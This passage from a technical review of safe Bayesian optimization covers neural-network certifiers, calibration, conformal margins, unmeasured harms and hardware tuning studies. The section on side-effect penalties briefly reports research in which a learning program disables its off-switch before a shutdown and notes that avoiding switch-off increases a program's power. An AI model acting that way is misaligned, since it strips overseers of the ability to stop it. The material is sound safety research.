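SafeOpt's β comes from a theorem that bounds a GP's error by a multiple of its standard deviation. The spread of an ensemble's predictions gives no such bound, because it measures how much the result of training depends on the random initialization, and all the networks can make the same mistake.

Suppose five networks are trained on the reactor's two runs, which had 1.5 bar of headroom at 80 °C and 1.0 bar at 90 °C. In this invented example, each network extrapolates almost linearly beyond 90 °C, with a slope between −0.045 and −0.055 bar per degree. At 95 °C they predict 0.75 bar with a standard deviation of 0.02 bar, while the GP predicted 0.59 bar with a standard deviation of 0.40 bar. With β = 2, the ensemble certifies every setting up to 107 °C, compared with 94 °C for the GP. If the headroom actually collapses at 96 °C, the ensemble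 certifies unsafe settings because all five networks make a similar error.

A Bayesian neural network's uncertainty is right on average if the plant is a typical draw from the network's prior. Engineers can hardly judge whether this holds, because the prior describes the network's weights, not the margin to the safety limit. In *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023) fitted networks of different designs to the same four data points. More or wider layers increased the uncertainty, and a narrow prior on the weights made it collapse.

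Last-layer methods come closer to a guarantee. If the features come from earlier data and stay fixed, the theorem applies, provided the user can justify assuming that the true headroom is a combination of those features with a bounded norm. Retraining the network during the search changes the kernel, which invalidates B just as refitting the length scale does. A network with infinitely wide layers is a GP with a fixed kernel, so the formula for β applies unchanged. Li and colleagues found that this model did especially well on problems with many variables, though the headroom's norm is no easier to bound under its kernel than under any other.

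### Less data can mean more confidence

Li and colleagues compared GPs with several kinds of network on standard test functions, six realistic problems and tasks with up to about 6,000 variables. Deep ensembles did relatively poorly, which was surprising given their reputation for good uncertainty estimates. Li and colleagues also found that training on less data could make an ensemble's spread narrower.

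Training adjusts a network's weights until the error on the data reaches a low point, and an ensemble is useful when its members end at different low points that correspond to different functions. Li and colleagues' explanation is that with few data, there are fewer distinct low points that training can easily find. On a test problem with five variables, they followed the error along a straight line between the weights of two networks, and the low points were much less distinct with little data than with more. The weights of ten separately trained networks were also more alike when data were scarce.

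This is the wrong behavior for a safety check, because a search depends most on its uncertainty estimates when it has the fewest results. With a fixed kernel, a new result can never widen a GP's band, so the band is widest at the start. Li and colleagues note that standard benchmark searches rarely exceed about 600 results, while the image data sets on which ensembles do well have tens of thousands of examples. Ensembles did far better in a 200-variable search that started with 2,000 results and ended with 3,000, but few physical machines will ever supply that many. Adding networks doesn't solve the problem either, since ensembles of different sizes performed similarly on many of the problems tested.

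Li and colleagues also built hybrids that took the prediction from one model and the uncertainty from another. On the higher-dimensional problems in one comparison, the best hybrid combined a Bayesian neural network's prediction with a GP's uncertainty. On the problem with about 6,000 variables, the infinitely wide network had both better predictions and better uncertainty than the GP. These hybrids are sensible for search, but nobody has shown that the GP's β is valid around another model's prediction.

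### What calibration does and does not measure

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For instance, 80 percent of readings should fall below the model's predicted 80th percentile. Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, tested how much calibration matters for a search without safety limits. They ran 1,000 searches with each type of model, on functions of one to ten variables. Each search began with 10 random trials and then chose 90 more. They then measured the models' calibration at 1,000 random settings and compared it with that of models trained on 100 random trials.

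The table gives the typical gap between the stated and observed percentages, as the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Model | Trained on random trials | Trained on the search's trials |
|---|---|---|
| GP | 5 points | 13 points |
| Deep ensemble | 6 points | 15 points |
| Random forest | 7 points | 20 points |
| Bayesian network with a fast approximation | 30 points | 34 points |

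Every model, including the GP, gets worse when a search chooses the trials. The GP's calibration was only slightly better than the ensemble's, so the reason to use a GP as the certifier is the theorem about its band rather than better average calibration.

Across all the models, worse calibration correlated with worse search results (0.28). Within a single type of model, the correlation disappeared for GPs, ensembles and random forests, and reversed for the Bayesian network. Foldager and colleagues conclude that the type of model matters more than its calibration. Their ensembles found settings almost as good as those the GPs found, but Li and colleagues' ensembles did not, so the ranking of models depends on the problems and the training.

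They also multiplied each model's standard deviation by a constant during the search. All the models were best calibrated with a constant above 1, so they had been somewhat overconfident. Yet small changes to the constant barely affected the search results, and at the same level of calibration error, overconfident models found better settings than underconfident ones. Someone who picks a network for its benchmark results may therefore pick an overconfident one, which does little harm in an ordinary search but leads to unsafe trials in a safe search.

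*Recalibration*, which corrects a model's stated percentages afterwards, needs more data than a search has. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the observed share at a stated level p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N) over N independent readings, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the readings. If a model's lower bound is too high 10 percent of the time, about one in eight tests of 20 readings will show no errors. When Foldager and colleagues recalibrated their models while tuning an image classifier, the calibration error of the GP and the ensemble increased on new data.

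All these figures are averages over the whole range, while a safe search works near the limit. Suppose 5 percent of settings lie close to the limit, and a network wrongly certifies 40 percent of those and makes no mistakes elsewhere. Its overall error rate is 2 percent, slightly below the 2.3 percent expected from a margin of two standard deviations. A search that expands along the limit would still be wrong in two out of five certificates.

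### An ensemble that looks for the boundary

Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, used an ensemble of five networks to model the limit. Their problems give only a yes/no result, because a design that fails returns no measurement. In all nine engineering problems they checked, including a pressure vessel and a gear train, the best design was on the boundary of the workable region. A certifier that is imprecise near the boundary will therefore miss good designs as well as admit bad ones.

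Their method, BE-CBO, allows a trial if

C(x) ≥ 0.5 − σ(x)

where C(x) is the ensemble's probability that the design works and σ(x) is the uncertainty of that probability. A design with a 38 percent chance of working passes if σ is 0.18 but fails if σ is 0.04. More uncertainty thus makes the rule more permissive, whereas it makes SafeOpt stricter. BE-CBO is a method for constrained optimization, where failed trials are acceptable, and Tian and colleagues state that it ignores any cost of failures, such as a burnt-out motor.

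BE-CBO was tested on 12 problems, with 200 trials per run and ten random starts per problem. It was consistently among the best methods, though a competitor slightly beat it on a 30-variable beam problem. Replacing the ensemble with a GP made the results clearly worse on about half the problems, and the ensemble also classified designs more accurately than the GP. This is good evidence that networks can learn complicated boundaries from yes/no results. It does not show that they beat a GP given numeric readings of the headroom, because the GP here also saw only yes/no results.

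The accuracy measure also has limited value for safety. Tian and colleagues tested the model at 10,000 random points and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of workable and unworkable designs that it labels correctly. A model that recognizes every workable design and 80 percent of the unworkable ones scores 90 percent, although it labels one in five unworkable designs as workable.

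The training method also affected the uncertainties. With standard training, the ensemble was overconfident and usually gave extremely low uncertainties. Tian and colleagues got more reasonable values from variational training, which fits a probability distribution instead of a single best answer. Two ensembles of the same design can therefore produce very different certificates.

### Certifying only where the networks agree

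Several recent methods try to recover a guarantee by stating where a network's predictions are reliable. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, do this for a controller that learns by trial and error. Their filter, UPSi, checks each action before the machine carries it out. An ensemble predicts how the machine will move, and each network gives both a next state and an estimate of the random noise. For each proposed action, the filter works as follows:

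1. Predict the region that the machine could reach at each of the next few steps, allowing for noise.
2. Require each region to lie within the safety limits and within the *certain set*, where the networks agree closely enough.
3. Require the last region to lie in a set of states from which the machine can stay safe indefinitely.
4. If the proposed action fails, use the closest action that passes.

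A state and action belong to the certain set if

noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance) ≥ ξ

on average over the state variables, where ξ is a threshold the user picks. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the networks' predictions differ by 0.05, the ratio is 0.8. As in SafeOpt, the process starts from something known to be safe, here a controller that keeps the machine within its limits. Data from that controller define the first certain set, which grows as the machine gathers more.

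Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the predicted regions contain every state the machine can reach. The proof assumes that, inside the certain set, the ensemble's average prediction is practically correct and its noise estimate is not too low. The first assumption is harder to justify because it relies on agreement being evidence of accuracy, and the five networks in the reactor example agreed and were wrong. The ratio also rises when the networks overestimate the noise. If they estimate the noise at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same disagreement gives a ratio of 0.94, so the certain set gets larger, though the predicted regions also widen.

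In a test on a simulated cart and pole, the predicted regions contained all 100,000 simulated paths, which supported the theorem. But the ensemble had learned from 30,000 simulated runs, and the researchers assumed that the constants in the formulas were known and that the path stayed within the certain set.

Frauenknecht and colleagues then tested a simplified filter on a simulated pendulum, the cart and pole, and a drone with 12 state variables, with eight random starts each. There were fewer violations than with an earlier network-based filter that had no certainty test, most clearly on the cart and the drone, and the controllers performed about as well as those trained without a filter. The researchers acknowledge that the simplifications give up the formal guarantee, so the results support the certainty test as a useful precaution but don't test the proof. Solving the filter's equations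 is also still too slow for real-time use.

### Expanding what a molecule generator can make

Lee, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery*, carry the idea of a reachable set over to molecules, peptides and proteins. Their starting point is a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into designs resembling its training data. It seldom produces valid designs unlike those it learned from. The method, ActFlow, repeats four steps:

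1. Compute the uncertainty about validity with the last-layer formula, using features from inside the generative model.
2. Generate designs with high uncertainty that the model can still produce with reasonable probability.
3. Have a checker label each design valid or invalid.
4. Retrain the model on the valid designs, and in some cases steer it away from the invalid ones.

The theorem has the same form as SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, after enough checks the model can generate everything reachable from its valid starting designs in a fixed number of small steps. The step size depends on a Lipschitz constant, with distance measured between features. The proof assumes a bounded norm and a validity score that varies smoothly with the features. It also treats the features as fixed and replaces retraining with an idealized update, although the algorithm takes its features from a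 network that it keeps retraining. Like SafeOpt's, the theorem gives no guarantee for valid regions cut off from the starting designs.

The table compares the original model with ActFlow and a simpler method that retrains on whatever valid designs the model produces. Coverage is the number of distinct clusters of valid designs.

| Task | Coverage: original | Coverage: simpler method | Coverage: ActFlow | Valid designs: simpler method | Valid designs: ActFlow |
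|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules | 36 | 89 | 144 | 59% | 57% |
| Peptides | 44 | 60 | 358 | 71% | 42% |
| Proteins | 67 | 50 | 103 | 88% | 84% |

ActFlow greatly increased variety, but more than half of the peptides it generated were invalid. Lee and colleagues state that an invalid design leads only to a rejected check, and that the method does not restrict its trials to a safe set. Its main guarantee is that it reaches valid designs, while SafeOpt's first guarantee is that no trial is unsafe. If each check meant synthesizing a compound that might explode, the user would need a separate safety test before step 3.

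### Conformal correction and its assumption

Conformal prediction can put a margin around any network's predictions. The engineer holds n results out of training. For each one, the software calculates how many standard deviations the prediction was above the reading. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and sets β to the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted error rate. With 99 results and an α of 5 percent, β is the 95th score. The lower edge of the band is then too high for the next reading at most 5 percent of the time.

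This holds only if the next case resembles the ones set aside, as if someone had shuffled them all together. A safe search breaks that condition because it chooses settings where the band just passes the test and moves away from the old data. In the reactor, results set aside between 80 and 90 °C would fit the five networks' straight line well and leave β small, but they contain no information about a collapse at 96 °C.

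Low error rates also require many results, at least 999 for an accepted rate of 0.1 percent. With fewer, the method cannot give a finite margin. Even with enough results, the rate is an average over all cases, so the errors may still cluster near the safety limit. The online conformal methods used with GPs do not need old and new cases to be alike, but they allow some violations.

### Tests before a network may certify anything

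A developer should test the network on its task in the search, predicting the safety of settings just beyond its data. To do this, the developer should hold out all the results near one part of the safety boundary, train on the rest, and repeat this for other parts. Holding out a random tenth of the results is not enough, because each held-out setting has close neighbors in the training data. The held-out data must include unsafe settings, which can come from a simulator, a test rig that operators are willing to damage, or records of past failures.

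An evaluation should report what share of the settings the network certified as safe are actually unsafe. As with a seed's operating record, it takes about 300 independent successes to show that this share is below 1 percent. The network tends to misjudge nearby settings together, so 300 neighboring settings provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests.

For these tests, the developer should train the network on as little data as it will have in the real search, for example the first 5, 10, 20 and 40 results, and record its standard deviation at the same held-out settings each time. If the standard deviation grows as data arrive, the early certificates were overconfident, as expected from Li and colleagues' finding. The developer can also repeat the training with new random starts, and a setting judged safe for only some of them should not pass.

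LoSBO's distance rule is the minimum standard. The table gives the number of whole-degree settings above 90 °C for three certifiers applied to the reactor's two runs, assuming the headroom drops below zero at 96 °C.

| Certifier | Newly certified | Unsafe among them |
|---|---|---|
| Distance rule, 0.2 bar per degree and 0.2 bar of noise | 4 | 0 |
| GP with β = 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The five networks with β = 2 | 17 | 12 |

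A network is worth using as a certifier only if it certifies more safe settings than the distance rule without certifying more unsafe ones. On images or molecules, where simple distance means little, the distance rule may certify almost nothing. A network could be much better there, but this would still need to be shown on held-out regions.

A network that is unsuitable as the safety check can still predict performance or propose the next trial, as the GP does in LoSBO, while a separate rule determines whether the trial is safe.

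## Looking for harms the constraints leave out

Every method so far protects only the quantities it is given limits for. If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt's theorem guarantees only that the search stays within the measured limits. Stenger and colleagues describe Bayesian optimization as treating a machine as a black box and needing only measurable performance outputs from it. This lets it work on many machines, but it also means that a harm nobody measures has no influence on the search.

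Suppose the reactor's operators have tried two recipes:

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Pressure headroom | 0.8 bar | 0.8 bar |
| Vibration headroom | 1.2 mm/s | 1.2 mm/s |
| Toxic by-product in the wastewater (not measured) | 2 g | 40 g |

The two recipes produce the same data, so no method can favor A, however wide its safety margin. If B's true yield is 82.1 percent, a search that runs long enough will choose B, which makes twenty times the by-product for a tenth of a point more yield. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a 2016 warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that a program may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

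Optimization pushes settings in one direction, for example hotter, faster or stronger, until performance stops rising or the settings reach a listed limit. Many harms grow in the same direction, so optimization is more likely to run into unlisted harms than a search that picks settings at random. SafeOpt also tests the edge of its safe set on purpose, even where performance is poor.

### A tremor-free number and an unhappy patient

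Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes implanted in the brain. In *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*, Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) used ordinary Bayesian optimization to choose the pulse frequency for two patients. The only objective was to reduce rigidity, which they measured with a motorized handle that turned the patient's forearm and recorded the resistance.

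On the first visit, they tested frequencies from 10 Hz upward in steps of 5 Hz. On the second, they tested four fixed frequencies and eight that the algorithm chose. After each change, the patients said whether they preferred the new setting or the previous one, considering both symptoms and side effects. A GP adapted to such comparisons turned each patient's 11 answers into a preference curve.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
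|---|---|---|
| Frequency the clinicians had set | 125 Hz | 150 Hz |
| Least rigidity | 155 Hz | 185 Hz |
| Strongest preference | 70 Hz | 89 Hz |

The algorithm chose the highest frequency the first patient could tolerate and the highest tested on the second. Both patients preferred frequencies between 70 and 110 Hz, which already gave about 80 percent of the greatest reduction in rigidity. With voltage and pulse width fixed, energy use rises in proportion to frequency, so getting the last fifth of the benefit more than doubled the drain on the battery, which the objective didn't account for.

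Louie and colleagues suggest that the patients noticed side effects the handle could not measure, such as changes in mood or less fluent speech, which high frequencies can cause. Two patients with 11 comparisons each are too few to establish the cause or the exact preferred frequency. But the gap between 70 and 155 Hz is large, and a safety test on rigidity would not have removed it, because the setting with the least rigidity passes such a test by the widest margin.

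### Where unlisted harms come from

Some harms have no sensor that can detect them. Louie and colleagues wrote that no method existed for automatically detecting the side effects of stimulation, so a clinician had to watch for them. A change in mood may be noticeable only to the patient.

Other harms appear after the measurement. Testing each setting in the Parkinson's study took about five minutes, including four for the stimulation to take effect. A side effect that needed half an hour to develop would have appeared about six settings later and been recorded under the wrong frequency. Machines can have the same problem. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, found that the controller settings from one flight still affected the next, even after they added a pause between flights.

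Wear builds up over many runs that each look harmless. In the gas-compressor study by Li and colleagues, worn compressors use more power, but the simulation bases wear on recorded data and elapsed time, not on how hard a compressor runs. The search therefore does not account for any extra wear its choices would cause. In an invented example, the reactor's current recipe uses up 0.1 percent of a seal's life per batch and a new one uses 0.5 percent. Thirty trials of the new recipe use up only 15 percent of the seal's life and raise no alarm. Once the plant adopts the recipe, each seal lasts 200 batches instead of 1,000.

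Harm can also fall on people or systems outside the experiment. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a hypothetical program that runs a chemical plant and earns a reward for production minus a penalty for the mass of waste. Some of the waste is harmless oxygen and some is toxic. Because the penalty depends on mass and not toxicity, the program favors a reaction that releases 1 kg of poison over one that releases 10 kg of oxygen.

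Finally, even a listed limit with a good sensor can move during the search, so that old readings no longer show where it is.

### Estimating a limit that nobody can measure

If a harm has no sensor during the search, past records may still allow an estimate, as in the method by Avery and colleagues for outcomes under standard care. That method lowers the permitted violation rate α to make room for the rate ε at which its estimated bound may be wrong:

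α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε)

With α = 5 percent and one estimate at ε = 1 percent, the search may aim for a violation rate of 4 percent. When a constraint contains several estimates, their error rates add up, so four estimates at 1 percent each leave about 1 percent for the search, and five leave nothing. Lowering ε takes more held-out records, as with any conformal bound.

The records must also resemble the new cases. If older patients make up 20 percent of the records from one hospital and 60 percent of the trial at another, the method gives each older patient's record a weight of 3 and every other record a weight of 0.5. The proof assumes these weights are right, and the true violation rate can exceed the target if they are not. When the patients change gradually, Avery and colleagues keep the records current by giving standard care at every other step, which uses half of the trials.

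They note that the same approach extends to any constraint with an estimated quantity, but for an unlisted harm the extension is weaker than the original. Standard care has a long record from which to estimate its outcome. Seal wear at 94 °C would have to be estimated from batches that never ran above 90 °C, and no weighting can make up for the missing records. A search would also get no warning of a poor estimate, because the violation feedback uses the estimated constraint.

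In their tests, the method kept violations below the chosen rate but was generally too cautious, since few of the violations it flagged were real. With a strict tolerance, it often fell back on the standard treatment. They add that controlling the violation rate is not enough by itself for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

### Following a limit that moves

Li and colleagues designed TVSafeOpt for safety limits that change over time. In one synthetic test, the moving boundary made the seed unsafe by round 30 and again by round 170. TVSafeOpt detected this, while SafeOpt kept classifying the seed as safe.

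In a compressor simulation, the sets of settings that TVSafeOpt certified as safe contained 73.9 percent fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but still included some. They also covered 40 percent less of the truly safe region, and the total performance lost over the search was 74.9 percent higher. *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems* (2025) applies a less strict form of the idea, constrained optimization with a model that includes time, to a simulated X-ray instrument. The algorithm corrects the drifting beam position while keeping the intensity above 90 percent of its initial value. In ten simulated experiments, almost 80 percent of the trials kept the position error below one micrometer.

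Holzapfel and colleagues deal with abrupt changes and do not assume a rate of change. Their algorithm, Event-Triggered SafeOpt, runs as follows:

1. Start from a backup controller and search with the usual version of SafeOpt.
2. After each flight, compare the reading with the GP's prediction.
3. If they differ too much, discard the old data, fly the backup controller and restart the search.
4. After a fixed number of flights, stop exploring and keep the best setting, but continue the comparison.

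The algorithm counts a difference as too large if

|reading − μ| > c (¾σ + ¼σₙ)

where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise and c grows slowly with the number of runs since the last restart. In the reactor, with a 10 percent error rate for the trigger and a common choice of c, the threshold for the third run is about 0.3 bar at 90 °C and 0.9 bar at 94 °C. The model predicted 0.66 bar at 94 °C, so a reading of −0.2 bar would open the relief valve without triggering a restart. The test is therefore least sensitive at the uncertain settings that SafeOpt prefers to try. It becomes much more sensitive once exploration ends.

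In simulation, Holzapfel and colleagues weakened an inner control loop of the quadcopter partway through each run. A SafeOpt search that kept exploring crashed in all 50 runs, while the new algorithm never crashed. On a real quadcopter, SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs whether it kept exploring or stopped early, and the new algorithm crashed in none. The difference on the real quadcopter is modest evidence, because a method that crashes 20 percent of the time would complete ten runs without a crash about one time in nine.

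The safety argument assumes that the backup controller works under all conditions, that the trigger detects every change that matters, and that the setting in use when a change happens does not immediately cause a failure. After each restart, the algorithm also resets its safety threshold to a performance roughly a quarter worse than the backup's. This works when poor tracking is an early sign of a crash. A reactor would need a fixed threshold, because its relief valve opens at the same pressure however badly the backup performs.

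### Precautions outside the model

A *hazard analysis* before the first trial is the most direct way to find missing constraints. Engineers go through the equipment part by part and ask what would happen if a flow, temperature or delay were higher, lower or reversed. If an optimizer will choose the settings, they should also examine the corners of the search range, because the search tends to end near them. Six variables give 64 corners, which a team can review, but ten give 1,024. The team should also review the optimizer's chosen setting before the plant adopts it, since that is only one setting to check.

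This analysis can find only the harms that someone thinks of, and some of those may have no sensor to detect them. Identifying such a harm can still justify narrowing the search range or asking the patient about it. Automated chemistry laboratories can also check each proposed experiment for known hazards before running it.

Extra sensors can help detect harms that nobody listed. Operators can stop the search whenever a reading leaves its historical range, without turning every reading into a constraint with its own GP. A search with 20 readings per run and 50 runs involves 1,000 checks. If each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, false alarms would interrupt 63 percent of searches. Reducing that to 5 percent requires alarm limits about four standard deviations from the mean, and such limits miss small changes. Operators can also return to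 the original setting every few runs. This adds little work, and a changed result there indicates wear, drift or an effect left over from earlier trials.

An *interlock* is a device, such as a relief valve, that stops the process independently of the optimizer. It still works if the kernel, the norm bound or the software is wrong. In the Parkinson's study, the clinician who set each frequency had this role and could end the stimulation. Unlike a valve, a person can respond to signs that nobody planned to measure, but no interlock can undo a harm that appears the next day.

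A search that relies on interlocks often is also more likely to see one fail. Suppose a relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred. If the plant needs it once every ten years, it fails about once in 1,000 years. If a search needs it five times in a month, the chance of at least one failure that month is about 5 percent.

Staying near the current operating point limits unlisted harms that grow gradually with distance from it. It does not protect against abrupt ones, and it assumes that the current point is good. In the Parkinson's study, a rule to stay within 20 Hz of the clinicians' setting would have capped the search at 145 and 170 Hz, but it would also have ruled out the 70 and 89 Hz settings that the patients preferred.

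### Penalizing side effects in general

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, have tried to discourage side effects without listing them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many future situations an action rules out. Their penalty, relative reachability, is

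d = (1/N) Σ max(R(b, s) − R(a, s), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states s of the world. R(a, s) measures how easily the program can reach s from its actual state a, and R(b, s) measures how easily it could reach s from a baseline state b, such as the state it would be in if it had done nothing. In a simplified case where R is either 1 or 0, pushing a box into a corner might put four of ten states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.4, while pushing it aside might put one out of reach, for a penalty of 0.1.

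Turner and colleagues generalize this to *attainable utility preservation*. They give the program a set of auxiliary goals and penalize any action that changes how well it could achieve each one, compared with doing nothing. They penalize increases too, because a program that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue its goals. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent several kinds of side effect. This suggests that actions that ruin the chance of achieving one goal tend to do the same for many others.

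The choice of baseline caused trouble in both studies. If the baseline is the starting state, the program has an incentive to take a dish of sushi off a restaurant's conveyor belt before a customer eats it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is a world where the program never acted, it may rescue a vase from the belt, collect its reward and put the vase back to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes both incentives but misses delayed effects. In an example from Turner and colleagues, disabling an off-switch shortly before a shutdown gets a penalty of 1 under this comparison, whereas a comparison with the shutdown itself would give 250. In their tests, the simplest version of the method did disable the switch. Looking several steps ahead can fix this but requires a model of the world.

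Lindner and colleagues raise further objections. Doing nothing is a dangerous baseline for a car on a highway or a reactor that needs constant cooling. In a chaotic environment every action changes a great deal, so the penalty may stop the program from acting at all. The size of a change also does not show whether it is harmful, as in their example of the plant's waste.

They also warn that the strength of the penalty, λ, may have only a narrow useful range. In an invented example, a mild new recipe gains 5 points of yield with a change of size 2, and a drastic one gains 10 points with a change of size 4.2. The score is the gain minus λ times the change, so the current recipe scores zero. The mild recipe scores highest only if λ is between about 2.3 and 2.5. An engineer who starts at λ = 3 and lowers it to 2 goes directly from no change to the drastic recipe. *RLVP* (2026), a study of penalties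 for AI agents, found that poorly designed penalties make agents stop acting. It recommends penalizing specific, checkable bad actions, which again requires a list of them.

The main difficulty for safe Bayesian optimization is that these penalties cover only what the description of the world includes. A run that cracked the reactor would incur a large penalty because it would rule out many later recipes. A by-product that poisoned a river would incur no penalty unless someone had included the river in the description, because the plant could still make everything it could before.

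*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) offers a way to choose λ. The method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and penalizes actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. It adjusts λ after each action, using the same kind of violation feedback as SAFE-BOCP. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the violation rate closely matched the target α. The guarantee holds only if someone observes the loss after every action. An unnoticed harm counts as a loss of zero and lowers λ, so the next action may differ more from the default.

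## Tuning robots, machines and process plants

Most researchers who tune real machines with Bayesian optimization run it without a safety test. Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, 57 used plain Bayesian optimization, 10 added unknown constraints that a trial may break, and 16 used safe exploration. The others used different extensions, such as models of crashes, and some combined several. The vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters.

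Stenger and colleagues conclude that the published methods are well ahead of what is used outside laboratory demonstrations. They also sort the studies by field, and matching the two lists shows which fields the 16 safe ones come from.

| Field | Hardware studies | With safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 |
| Walking and other locomotion | 28 | 2 |
| Robot manipulation | 17 | 1 |
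| Medical devices and therapy | 17 | 0 |
| Industrial and process control | 11 | 5 |
| Cars | 5 | 1 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

Some studies appear under more than one field, so the middle column adds up to 112. Safe exploration is most common in industry, probably because an unplanned stop there interrupts production, while a small robot can often resume testing after a fall. But eleven industrial studies are a small sample, and two of the five that used safe exploration come from the same team. The lists also omit a safe car-steering trial that the review mentions in its text. Researchers in the other 94 studies may have limited risk in other ways, such as narrowing the search range, keeping a person at the stop button or choosing a machine that survives failures.

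### Four machines compared

Berkenkamp and colleagues began this line of work by flying a quadrotor. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) tuned the steering of a self-driving car. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (König, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) tuned a rotational drive, a motor that turns a part to an exact angle. *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (König, Krishnadas and colleagues, 2024) tuned a type of positioning axis common in semiconductor production.

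| Machine | Parameters | Safety limits | Seed | Margin | Runs | Violations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 2 | Flight score | −0.4, −0.4 | β = 2 | 30 | 0 | Smooth, fast flight |
| Car, first test | 1 | Distance from path, yaw rate | 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Slope and noise limits | 15 | 0 | 70% better than the seed |
| Car, second test | 3 | Same | A setting from the first test | Slope and noise limits | 13 | 0 | 28% better than the new seed |
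| Rotational drive | 3 | Vibration, tracking error | 15, 0.05, 3 | β = 3 | 250 | 0 | Good settings for five conditions |
| Positioning axis | 4 | Vibration | 200, 600, 1000, 0 | β = 3 | 300 | 0 at the final settings | Better than the built-in tuning |

### Robots and cars

The quadrotor search ran without human help, and Berkenkamp and colleagues report that a laptop chose each setting in well under a second. The first three flights stayed close to the seed because neighboring settings first had to be shown safe. The search then sampled the rest of the safe region coarsely and finished with smaller steps around the best setting. In later flights, the same group tuned the controller for different flying speeds, treating speed as a context.

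Safe Bayesian optimization has rarely been tried on walking robots. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes a trial in which Widmer and colleagues used it to tune both the gait and the feedback controller of a real robot. The trial also used contexts, which matter because the best gait may depend on how rough the ground is. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* instead used failed runs of a four-legged robot to learn which settings to avoid.

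In the steering trial, an Opel Astra drove laps of a closed track at up to about 55 km/h. Menn and colleagues scored each lap by the average tracking error plus the largest distance from the planned path, and the car had to stay within 2 meters of that path. To check stability, the software added a false error of 1 meter to the measured position on a straight, mimicking a gust of side wind. The yaw rate, the speed at which the car rotates about its vertical axis, then had to stay below 0.2 radians per second. This second limit was necessary because a controller that follows the bends closely can still make the car swing from side to side on a straight.

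The algorithm extends LoSBO to several constraints. LoSBO uses a maximum slope and a noise limit to certify settings as safe. Menn and colleagues assumed that moving the parameter across its whole range would change the yaw rate by at most 1.5 radians per second. A lap's headroom can't exceed the threshold of 0.2, and the noise limit in their simulations was 0.1. If they used the same noise limit on the car, one lap could certify settings at most one fifteenth of the range away ((0.2 − 0.1)/1.5).

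That slope limit came from expert judgment and simulation. In the simulation study, Menn and colleagues had used a limit of 3, twice as high. LoSBO's guarantee holds for the car only if the lower limit is right.

The car did not stop between laps, so the software had to choose the next setting during the current lap. It used the model's prediction as a temporary result for that lap, then looked for the most uncertain candidate. This works because a GP's uncertainty depends on which settings were tested, not on the results. The software computed the safe set from completed laps only.

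During the tests, a communication protocol fault gave the optimizer some wrong readings. Menn and colleagues take the trial as evidence that the method is robust to such errors. However, the error in a reading can exceed the assumed noise limit, which invalidates the guarantee. LoSBO also relies on each reading separately, so one reading that greatly overstates the safety margin can lead it to certify an unsafe setting. With a slope limit of 1.5, every 0.015 radians per second of excess error extends the certified region by one percent of the range.

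In simulation, Menn and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times with one, two and three parameters. Neither their algorithm nor the multi-constraint version of SafeOpt broke a limit, so these tests don't show that the slope rule is safer.

A trial on an autonomous race car broke its limits although it tuned only one number, which scaled the accelerations that the car's planner could demand. Wischnewski and colleagues ran the trial in 2019 and, according to Stenger and colleagues, traced the violations to wrong GP parameters. Stenger and colleagues list the trial's margin as β = 2. Racing is hard to model with a GP because lap times improve until the tires lose grip, and control then worsens abruptly. A length scale that fits the gentler settings is likely to be too long where grip is lost.

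Partly for this reason, many safe hardware studies, including Schillinger and colleagues' 2017 work on fuel-pressure control, fix the GP parameters before the first run. Fixing them does not help if the chosen values are wrong.

### Drives and positioning machines

A motor's load changes during use, and settings that are safe with one load can be unsafe with another. König and colleagues simulated such changes in the rotational drive. The search minimized the average position error while limiting the strongest vibration in the torque signal and the largest position error. They doubled the drive's moment of inertia after 100 runs and restored it after another 100. The algorithm estimated the load from the noise in the velocity signal and used the estimate as a context. It broke neither limit in ten repetitions.

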